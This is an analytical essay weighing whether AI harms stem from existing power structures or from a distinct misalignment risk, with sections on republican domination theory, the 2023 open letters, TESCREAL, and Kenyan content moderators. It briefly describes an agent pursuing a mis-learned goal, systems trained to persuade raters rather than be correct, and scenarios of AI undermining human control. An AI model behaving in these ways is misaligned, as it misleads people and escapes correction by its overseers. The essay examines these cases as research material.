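# AI harms: part of wider systems of domination, or a distinct risk?

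## The two views and what they disagree about

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what sort of problem it is. Some treat its harms as part of old struggles over power, labour and inequality: employers use software to discipline workers, governments use it to investigate people on welfare, and a handful of companies profit. On this domination view, explaining and fighting such harms means examining power relations that are older than the technology. Others think that advanced AI brings a danger with a cause of its own. People may lose control of the systems they build, and in the worst case humanity may die out. On this distinct-risk view, fairer power relations would not be enough to remove that danger. The disagreement became more prominent in the spring of 2023, after two widely publicised open letters about extreme risks from AI.

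The two views roughly correspond to two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) defines AI ethics as research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. It defines AI safety as research that tries to secure highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers from both fields and found that only safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, while ethics papers gave far more attention to present effects on working conditions and the environment. The match between communities and views is loose, though, since a researcher can spend a career measuring bias in hiring software without any theory of domination. *Whose Safety?* also acknowledges that some of the separation between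 the fields results from its own definitions, because it counts work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem.

### A software boss and a moved coin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses the economist Yanis Varoufakis's description of warehouse and delivery workers whose managers are programs. The software assigns the work, generates its own standard of efficiency and penalises workers who fall short by cutting their paid hours or even dismissing them. The workers usually have no way to contest the outcome. They are complaining about a program that does roughly what the firm wants, not about a malfunction.

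The distinct-risk view starts from systems that do something nobody wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin in later tests, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No one in the experiment held unfair power over anyone else, and running the laboratory more democratically would not have prevented the error. Nothing was at stake in the experiment, which illustrates how training can instil a goal that no one chose but is not evidence on its own that this will ever produce a catastrophe.

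### Power that nobody has to use

In ordinary speech, to dominate people is to push them around. Political philosophers mean something more exact, and the most influential definition comes from Philip Pettit, who helped to revive the republican thought of ancient Rome. As Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reports it, one person has dominating power over another to the extent that he or she has:

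1. a capacity to interfere,
2. which he or she can use on an arbitrary basis,
3. in some of the choices that the other is in a position to make.

The word "capacity" is central to the theory because it means that someone can dominate others without interfering with them. A kind slaveholder who never gives an order still dominates the people he owns, because whether he leaves them in peace depends on his mood. "Arbitrary" means roughly that the powerful can act at will, without an effective check. A judge also interferes with people's lives, but does not dominate them as long as effective controls bind the judge. Domination can also be partial, since the definition refers to some choices rather than all of them. An employer may dominate a worker's choice of hours but not her choice of religion.

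A warehouse firm that may cut hours whenever it likes therefore dominates its staff even in a month when it cuts no one's hours. A promise to be gentle does not end this domination. Pettit asks for external safeguards, chiefly legal institutions, that remove the power to interfere at will. By the same reasoning, a company's pledge to use AI responsibly, however sincere, gives no protection against domination. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this reasoning to a benevolent superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

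A definition of domination based on capacity risks covering nearly everyone. A man with a gun in a park could shoot any of the people on the grass. If he therefore dominates all of them, the concept hardly discriminates, but if he dominates only the person he is aiming at, domination is just interference. Gädeke answers that domination requires a capacity created and sustained by norms and practices that regularly empower some people and disempower others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with a mugger who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. The mugger has power over his victim for the moment, but law and custom still mark him as someone whom others may own. On this account, a lone hacker with a program would resemble the mugger, while an employer or a state agency, whose power rests on contracts and statutes, is a much better candidate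 for a dominator.

### Can a market dominate anyone?

Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett deny that norms and laws themselves dominate people, however much they matter. They argue that domination is dependence on somebody's will, and only agents have wills. The agent may be a person, a company or a state, but not a system.

The challenge to them draws on the labour republicans, nineteenth-century American radicals who turned the revolution's language of independence against wage labour. Thomas Skidmore, who founded a workers' party in New York, wrote that a "sword of want" could extort consent to servitude as surely as a conqueror's sword. George McNeill of the Knights of Labor, a national workers' organisation, said that wage-labourers "assent but they do not consent". The political theorist Alex Gourevitch retells this history for OxPol. His *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation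 of Work* argues that Pettit's school lacks an adequate conception of structural domination, which lies in institutions, markets or norms and needs no single identifiable master. A worker can leave any particular employer but not employers as such, because someone who owns no productive property has no reasonable alternative to selling her labour to someone who does.

Pettit and Lovett draw almost the opposite lesson from the freedom to quit. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, explains that both present exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination, because no single buyer or seller sets the price and a worker whom one boss mistreats can easily find another. Neo-republicans therefore tend to think a universal basic income would make the freedom to quit real, whereas the labour republicans wanted workers to own production cooperatively.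 Bryan accepts Gourevitch's conclusion but gives a different reason for it. He argues that people are dependent because they need the permission or cooperation of others to do productive work at all, and this can be true even of people with decent alternatives to a wage.

William Clare Roberts finds a still wider claim in Karl Marx, that capitalists are dominated as well as workers. Capitalists also depend on the market, he told Polychroniou in *Dismantling Domination*, and "must act as they do or be replaced by other, more effective capitalists". Everyone's livelihood depends on the unpredictable decisions of many other people, and Roberts calls this impersonal domination.

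Kandiyali (2022), in *Should socialists be republicans?*, objects that buyers and sellers are too anonymous and scattered to form an agent with a will, so there is no one to do the dominating. He adds that a market curbs the whims of the powerful, since an employer who keeps acting on them is likely to go out of business. He still thinks that people at the mercy of market forces are unfree, but in the sense that they do not govern themselves. If a lottery settled every economic question, for example, people would have no master but would still not be running their own affairs.

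The general reply to structural accounts is called the facilitation view. It holds that laws, markets and customs supply power, and that the agents who hold this power do the dominating. Gourevitch is closer to this view than his vocabulary suggests. According to Kandiyali, he too accepts that structures cannot dominate, and holds that capitalists dominate workers by deliberately upholding a structure that leaves workers vulnerable. Gädeke and the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan go further, arguing that a woman who avoids every man who could control her still lives among people whose shared norms define what she is and give her no say in it.

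These accounts support different remedies for the warehouse. On the facilitation view, the firm uses the software to dominate its workers, so they need a check on the firm, such as a union or a right of appeal against automated dismissal. If Roberts is right, the owners are also under pressure from rivals who could buy the same software, and a check on one firm may only shift its business to a rival. Kandiyali has a strong objection to calling that pressure domination in Pettit's sense, but it does little to show that the pressure is harmless or that workers could escape it by restraining a single employer.

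### Misalignment, loss of control and existential risk

The distinct-risk argument relies on a narrow meaning of "misaligned", in which an AI system pursues ends that its makers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a broader definition, which covers any system with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This breadth can cause confusion. The warehouse program suits the firm, but it could still count as misaligned under the broader definition because it may conflict with what the workers or the wider public want.

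This can happen in at least two ways. Developers may give the system an imperfect stand-in for the goal they intended. In one experiment that the report describes, people rated AI systems' answers, and training on those ratings made the systems more persuasive to the raters but no more often correct. Or the developers' goal may be fine, but the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training, as the coin-collecting agent did.

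Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. According to the same report, the systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity. The propensity could come from misalignment, or from somebody designing or instructing a system to escape control.

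Definitions differ over how bad and how lasting a loss of control must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for people to regain control, while other prominent definitions describe a situation with no clear path back. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators, which, read literally, would include the agent that missed the coin. Stix and colleagues propose sorting events by severity and persistence into three groups. Deviations are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it with difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Evidence of the mild kind does not establish the extreme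 kind, but both enthusiasts and critics of the distinct-risk view conflate the two.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) gives two premises for the case that AI poses such a risk. The first is that people can build machines, perhaps soon, that are vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world. The second is that such machines may put other goals above human welfare unless someone makes sure they do not. A dictatorship that obedient AI made permanent would also be an existential catastrophe, and one that consisted of domination.

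### Three claims and two questions

Much of the disagreement mixes together three separate claims about what causes the harm, what would prevent it, and where attention and money should go. Settling one does not settle the others. For example, a bacterium causes cholera, but sewers did much to end it in cities, and whether poor districts got sewers was a political question.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI, shares the domination view's account of job losses and the distinct-risk view's account of takeover. He expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment, and said in an interview quoted by Fortune, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." He also thinks machines much smarter than people could displace humanity. Häggström quotes him calling this a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though Hinton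 wants people to confront those urgently too.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. They also argue, as MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* summarises, that the best way to avoid existential risk is to build strong research communities that work on the better-understood risks of concrete systems. A person could accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks misalignment is a danger in its own right could still agree that practice on present failures is the best preparation for larger ones, while someone who blames the people who control AI could doubt that research communities will ever restrain them.

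Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that highly capable AI might arrive and pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. It therefore accepts much of the distinct-risk view about the cause of the danger but disagrees about its priority. The commentary also cited evidence that improvement in AI had recently slowed, which progress since then no longer supports. The argument from limited resources still stands, but only if attention to one danger is taken from the other. Häggström treats whether this happens as an empirical question, separate from whether the existential risk is real.

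The ethics statement of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents, as one ethical perspective, the view that priorities should reflect how likely harms are now and what structural incentives exist, as well as how bad the worst case could be. It adds that effective mitigation may depend on first correcting imbalances in who controls AI infrastructure, capital and information. This view is compatible with believing that a misaligned system would be dangerous whoever controlled it.

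Two questions help separate the claim about cause from the rest. Would the harm remain if power were fairly shared but the technology were the same? Would it remain if the same people held power without the technology? The harm in the coin example would remain in the first case, because a fair society could train the same faulty agent, but not in the second, because there would be no agent. The answers for the warehouse are nearly the reverse. Most of the workers' complaint would disappear if they ran the warehouse and could overrule the program, but a foreman without the software who had the same right to cut their hours would dominate them as the software's owner does now. A harm that disappears in both cases needs the power and the technology together. If it remains in both, it has some other source, or it has two causes and either is enough to produce it.

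A defender of the domination view can fairly object that the question about shared power holds too much fixed, since a fairer society might never build the dangerous system, or might build it slowly and stop at the first bad sign. That may be true, but it is a point about remedy and leaves open what would happen if such a society built the system anyway. It also depends on what "fairly shared" means, because worker-owned AI companies that competed for customers would still face the pressure Roberts describes to match their rivals or lose their place to them.

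## The 2023 pause letter and the reply from the authors it cited

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies refused. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The letter also proposed lasting measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer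 Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk.

The letter presented AI's dangers as four questions: whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. A defender of the domination view could have written the first two, while the last two belong to the distinct-risk view. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the institute cited twelve works in a footnote, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to *Whose Safety?*, the 2021 paper led Google to fire one of its authors, Timnit Gebru.

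Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and rejected its account of the problem. Put as an argument, their reply runs roughly as follows:

1. The harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".
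2. People are suffering these harms now. Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce old forms of oppression, and power is gathering in a few hands.
3. Talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and makes the machine look like the responsible party.
4. Regulation should therefore bind the companies, and the people most affected should have a say in it.

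### Testing the reply

Both sides agree that companies build the systems and should answer for them. The letter blamed laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a line that Gebru and colleagues quote with approval. But knowing who is responsible for a harm does not explain how it happens. When a boiler explodes, the factory's owners are responsible, but inspectors still need to know what makes boilers explode. Similarly, the researchers who trained the coin-collecting agent were responsible for it, although none of them chose the goal it learned. Loss of control would also result from what people and corporations do, so the claim that they are the ones acting does not count against that risk.

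The philosopher Mark Alfano made a sharper version of the claim in a comment on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He wrote that the risk is losing control to the ultra-wealthy, such as Musk, and not to AI. That is an alternative to the letter's fear only if someone who gained power over everyone else could be sure of keeping control of AI, and Alfano gave no reason to think they could.

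The harms on the list are real, and the letter did little about most of them. It did not mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work went into the models. But the complaint that it addressed "none of the ongoing harms" is slightly overstated, because the letter raised questions about propaganda and jobs and called for liability. On the day of the reply, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) listed discrimination, the concentration of economic power and damage to labour as deeply concerning. It also said that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges", though this answer would have been better if it had been in the letter itself.

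Present harm from AI does not show that the feared future harm is unreal. Coal mine owners exposed miners to lung disease while smoke from the same coal was slowly warming the planet. The miners' illness was urgent and had identifiable culprits, but it was no evidence about the climate. If anything, present harm should make people more worried about the future, because a company that neglects its visible victims is unlikely to take much care over a danger it cannot see. One of the letter's other citations, a 2022 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, treats present-day AI as a possible contributor to existential risk. Gebru and colleagues call the larger danger "imaginary", but that claim requires a separate argument about what the systems could become.

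They offer part of one in their objection to "digital minds". They write that such language deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the text, and so into trusting what it produces. This is a good criticism of the letter's vocabulary, but it bears on the danger only if the danger requires a mind. Marcus Arvan, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, thought it did not. He gave the example of the ghosts in the video game Pac-Man, which are simple algorithms with no inner life but still chase and kill the player's character. Arvan argued that what matters is whether people can predict and control behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. A graduate student replied that a chatbot shows such behaviour only when prompted, and only until the user closes the session. That was a fair answer in 2023, but it is much weaker now that companies sell agents that work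 on a task for hours and use other software to do it.

The two documents propose more similar rules than their tone suggests. Both call for labels on synthetic media and liability for builders. Gebru and colleagues add that companies should disclose their training data and the design of their models, and they insist that the race to build ever larger systems is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation can change. The people they think deserve a say include gig workers, artists, immigrants facing automated borders and people traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. The pause would have helped none of them, because it would have left every existing product on the market. Disclosure and liability also leave a gap, because liability compensates people after the damage. That suits a wrongful dismissal or a stolen drawing, but not a harm that leaves nobody to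 sue or be sued. A person worried about both kinds of harm would need rules from both documents.

The statement of 30 May 2023 proposed no rules and said little more than that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and said the most severe were hard to speak about. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why anyone would keep improving a technology that frightened them so much. She also quoted Emily Bender,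 a linguist and co-author of the March reply, who compared the signatories to a Scooby-Doo villain shouting about a monster to distract everyone from his own practices.

Bender's reply fits the May statement better than the March letter. The letter's signatories asked companies to stop doing something profitable, whereas a chief executive could sign the statement and change nothing. At least one critic, Seth Lazar, seems to have made this distinction. Daily Nous listed him among the early signatories of the March letter, and he later wrote the reply to the May statement with Howard and Narayanan.

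### Longtermism and eugenics

Gebru and colleagues also argued that the fear of extinction comes from "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They pointed out that the letter's last footnote named eugenics as an example of a technology with merely "potentially catastrophic" effects, although eugenics has done real harm since the nineteenth century.

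Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, developed the charge into a full argument in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want humanity's descendants to become something more than human and spread through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do the most good that evidence and calculation allow. The seventh group is the longtermists. Their thesis, summarised on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute where Gebru works, is that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task, has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and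 Torres argue that racist, ableist and similar attitudes therefore remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the systems' makers use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

The paper is thus aimed as much at the people who want to build AGI as at those who fear it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and doomers to the same origins.

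Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants much of this but denies that it adds up to one creed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the best invention in history, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, thinks it will kill everyone unless research stops. They do share some premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises that a medieval peasant would find very strange, and they are still separate parties. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in colonising space. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defended a left-wing futurism on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), went further and put "conspiracy theories" in the title of their reply. That is too strong, because the movements do overlap in people and ideas,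 as Brennan accepts, and one can point this out without alleging a hidden plot.

Treating the bundle as a unit can still lead to mistakes. In a 2026 review of the existential-risk literature, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But by Brennan's account, Andreessen says that people who push for delay have the blood of sick children on their hands.

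The link to eugenics also needs care, because the word covers very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) notes that its literal meaning, good birth, describes an aim most parents would accept, while its history includes forced sterilisation and Nazi mass murder. An enthusiast for human enhancement may be a eugenicist in the literal sense without believing in a hierarchy of races. Gebru and Torres need the stronger connection, and they look for it in the movements' reliance on IQ and on a conception of intelligence that early eugenicists also used. That is a reasonable objection to someone who ranks people by IQ, but it applies much less to someone who worries that a trained system will pursue the wrong goal.

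Even if the genealogy is right in every detail, it does not follow that AI is safe. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to expose racial bias in software. But an idea's origin can still matter. If people believe something because their friends and funders do, their belief is poor evidence for it, and outsiders should ask to see the reasons. Origins can also explain which questions researchers ask. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a map of the dispute, records the suggestion that elites focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them until it has hurt everyone else. This might explain the finding in *Whose Safety?* that eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities, though the study's definitions classed most work on discrimination as ethics rather than safety.

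The same authors quote Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, responding to a question about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everyone is dead, the other issues "cease to even matter". This logic is hard to fault, but it is no reason to neglect the other issues in the meantime, because people who may die in thirty years still need fair trials now.

Fear of extinction does not depend on longtermism. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI mostly expect the danger within decades, so people now alive are at risk too. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Longtermists multiply the stakes by counting everyone who might otherwise have been born. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is factual, over whether AI might soon drive humanity extinct. People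 who think it might are worried about AI, and the rest are worried about something else, such as climate change.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) addresses the factual question directly by challenging a leading argument for existential risk, the claim that almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to seek power. According to the paper, if the challenge succeeds, the case for longtermism may also weaken, and poverty, global health and climate change may look relatively more pressing. A successful objection of this kind would give people a reason to be less afraid, which the genealogy cannot do.

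One argument in the 2024 paper does not depend on eugenics and deserves more attention than it has had. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific application against standard principles, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. The pause letter described the same problem when it complained of machines that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control".

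### The argument from 2025 onwards

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the March reply into a book, *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as a marketing label for a collection of unrelated technologies, describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text, and argue that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia promote the same exaggeration. Lee Vinsel calls criticism that relies on such exaggeration "criti-hype". Their point about the label is helpful because a program that scores welfare claims and a program that writes essays need different rules. The word "con" is riskier because it ties a complaint about power to the claim that the product does not work.

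*Artificial Power* (2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, depends less on that bet. Its chapter *The AGI Mythology* recounts how companies such as OpenAI revived the idea of AGI in the 2010s and later made the term "central to their marketing efforts". The chapter's subtitle calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". An objection about wages or water looks petty beside a machine that is supposed to cure diseases, and the rhetoric can have that effect even if the machine does cure them.

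The most careful of these critics are Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that future people matter, but they object on three grounds to the reasoning that usually accompanies these concerns.

- **Determinism.** Many writers treat superintelligence as a fixed point to which policy must adapt, when societies could decide whether to build it. This fits Altman's announcement that his company knows how to build AGI. It fits the pause letter poorly, since a call to stop presupposes that stopping is possible.
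- **False precision.** A survey of experts yields personal judgements, not frequencies like those of a tossed coin. Multiply even a one per cent guess by a nearly infinite number of future lives and the result outweighs any present claim.
- **An illusion of neutrality.** Everyone opposes extinction, so a calculation about it looks impartial. But dignity and rights do not fit into the sum, and whatever does not fit drops out.

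The complaint about precision is a serious objection to setting budgets with astronomical numbers, but a weaker one to the modest figure of 80 million. The one per cent chance used there is still a guess, but treating the chance as zero is also a guess, and governments have to act on guesses about events that have never happened. Loi and colleagues also make a good point about selective attention. They argue that human rights violations could erode democracy until states can no longer cooperate against any catastrophe, and they find this path about as plausible as misalignment and much less studied. They also claim that the longtermist framework is "designed to override the other", so real dialogue is impossible while it dominates. Brennan's description of practice counts against this claim. Large effective altruist funders support both causes that help present people and causes that help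 future people, and many of the philosophers involved regard calculations in which a minute chance of catastrophe justifies killing as a paradox to solve.

The review that misplaced Andreessen is more useful on the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), all affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, searched two large databases of peer-reviewed work on 27 September 2024. They found 233 entries and read 81 papers closely. A considerable proportion defined dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. Many gave numerical estimates for things that can't be known, such as a five per cent chance of AGI within a few years. Almost none discussed chips, energy, ownership or politics. In one exception, Leggett compared runaway AI to capitalism, a "corporate market machine" whose single goal is a return on capital,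 which is close to what Roberts means by impersonal domination. The reviewers conclude that the futures in this literature are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritise.

The review by Bareis and colleagues is damaging to the 81 papers, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself. They acknowledge that their databases miss part of the field and that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so the best version of the argument may well lie outside their sample. The argument also doesn't require AI to be conscious, the feature they criticise most, since the agent that ran to the wrong spot for its coin was not conscious.

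### What the models of 2026 have overtaken

Some of the scepticism rested on claims about ability that are now out of date. Gebru and colleagues thought the letter's phrase "human-competitive intelligence" overstated what the systems could do. For programming and much of mathematics, the phrase now understates their ability. Goudarzi wrote in 2023 that language models "aren't very good at innovating". In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which settled a question that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The Karlsruhe review's complaint that researchers infer general ability from benchmarks does not apply to results like this,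 because an open problem has no known solution.

Alfano expected a shortage of good human writing to hold the models back, but it has not stopped them. He was right that they would not soon take all the jobs. The Karlsruhe review relies on the philosopher David Thorstad for its claim that hardware growth is slowing. Thorstad was referring to the shrinking of transistors, which does face physical limits, but companies have added computing power by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

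Thorstad mainly criticised the idea that AI will improve itself at an explosive rate, and his demand for extraordinary evidence of this still stands. In a second report that month, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

None of this weakens the claims about who owns the systems, whose work went into them, or who answers for the damage. A company that gains power by selling a product that works is more worrying than one whose product doesn't. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and so has ceded the debate about it to the right. Defenders of the domination view could drop the claim that AI is a con with very little damage to their case, and could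 then ask who should control such capable machines.

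## The Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content

The March reply asked regulators to listen to people traumatised by filtering AI output. Many of the best-documented cases come from Nairobi, where outsourcing firms hire people for two related jobs. Data labellers describe text, pictures or video so that an AI system can learn from the examples. Content moderators look at reported posts on platforms such as Facebook and decide which to remove.

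In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) traced how this labour went into ChatGPT. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from text scraped from the internet. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to remove toxic text from the training data by hand, so OpenAI trained a second AI system to detect it. Workers read passages and labelled those that described sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, and the detector learned from their labels. OpenAI confirmed that the detector became part of ChatGPT, where it could stop a toxic answer before the user saw it. The labelling also helped OpenAI clean its training data.

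### Who paid whom

The labellers worked for Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and Sama assigned about three dozen people in Kenya to the job. Perrigo worked out the hourly rates from contracts, payslips and interviews. Sama gave higher figures for the workers' pay.

| Payment | Hourly rate |
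|---|---|
| OpenAI to Sama | $12.50 |
| Sama to senior staff who checked the labels | up to $2 after tax |
| Sama to the junior labellers, who were the majority | $1.32 to $1.44 after tax |
| Sama's own figure for its workers | $1.46 to $3.74 after tax |
| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, for comparison | $1.52 |

Sama said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders, so the gap between the first two rows was not all profit. The comparison with receptionists is rough because minimum wages are normally stated before tax. But the junior rate included a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material, on top of a basic salary of about $170. Workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them over 1,000 words long, while Sama put the target at 70. Labeling 250 would leave about two minutes for each passage.

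Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. The company said the contracts came to about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling a labeller's take-home pay of $1.44 an hour for all of those hours would have added about $17,000, plus tax. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

### What the psychiatrist found

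The medical evidence concerns Facebook moderators, not the people who labelled text for OpenAI. Sama ran a moderation centre in Nairobi for Meta, Facebook's owner, from 2019 until early 2023. About 200 people lost their jobs when that work ended, and 185 moderators sued. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 volunteered to be examined by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports with the court in December 2024.

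*The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that Kanyanya found severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 81 per cent of the people he examined. Their symptoms had lasted at least a year after the work stopped. At least 40 people were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines, and four had developed a fear of clusters of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies. Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause.

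People who volunteer for an examination may be sicker than those who stay away, and all of these volunteers had a legal claim that a diagnosis would support. The reported figures also include no comparison with similar Nairobi workers in other jobs. Still, 81 per cent of 144 is about 117 people, which is about 63 per cent of all 185 claimants even if none of the others had severe PTSD. The share among all moderators could be lower, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a number that size. There is much less evidence about the OpenAI project. Perrigo interviewed four workers, and all four said the job had scarred them mentally.

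Meta and its contractors deny the moderators' claims and say they provided mental health professionals (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

### The lawsuits, the associations and pay in 2026

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama recruited in 2019, brought the first case in May 2022. He accused Sama and Meta of human trafficking, union busting and inadequate mental health support. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he said in his filings that job adverts used terms such as "call centre agents" and gave no warning about the content. The larger group sued in March 2023, alleging unfair dismissal. They also said that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

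Meta argued that it did no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Kenyan judges rejected both arguments, according to an overview of the litigation by Toussaint Nothias of New York University. One judge called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases continue. Mediation had already failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using it to buy time.

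By April 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued, the full hearing had not begun. That month the judge ordered a Meta director and several other witnesses to face cross-examination in the combined case, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The courts have so far decided where the moderators may sue and whom, but have not found that the companies trafficked or mistreated anyone.

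A new dispute had meanwhile begun in February 2026, when Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers that they were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, including scenes of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. Meta ended the contract less than two months later. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported the redundancy notices that followed, and The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reported a notice period of six days. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards but would not say which ones. In August, 30 former workers sued both companies for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, and asked the court to void their secrecy agreements.

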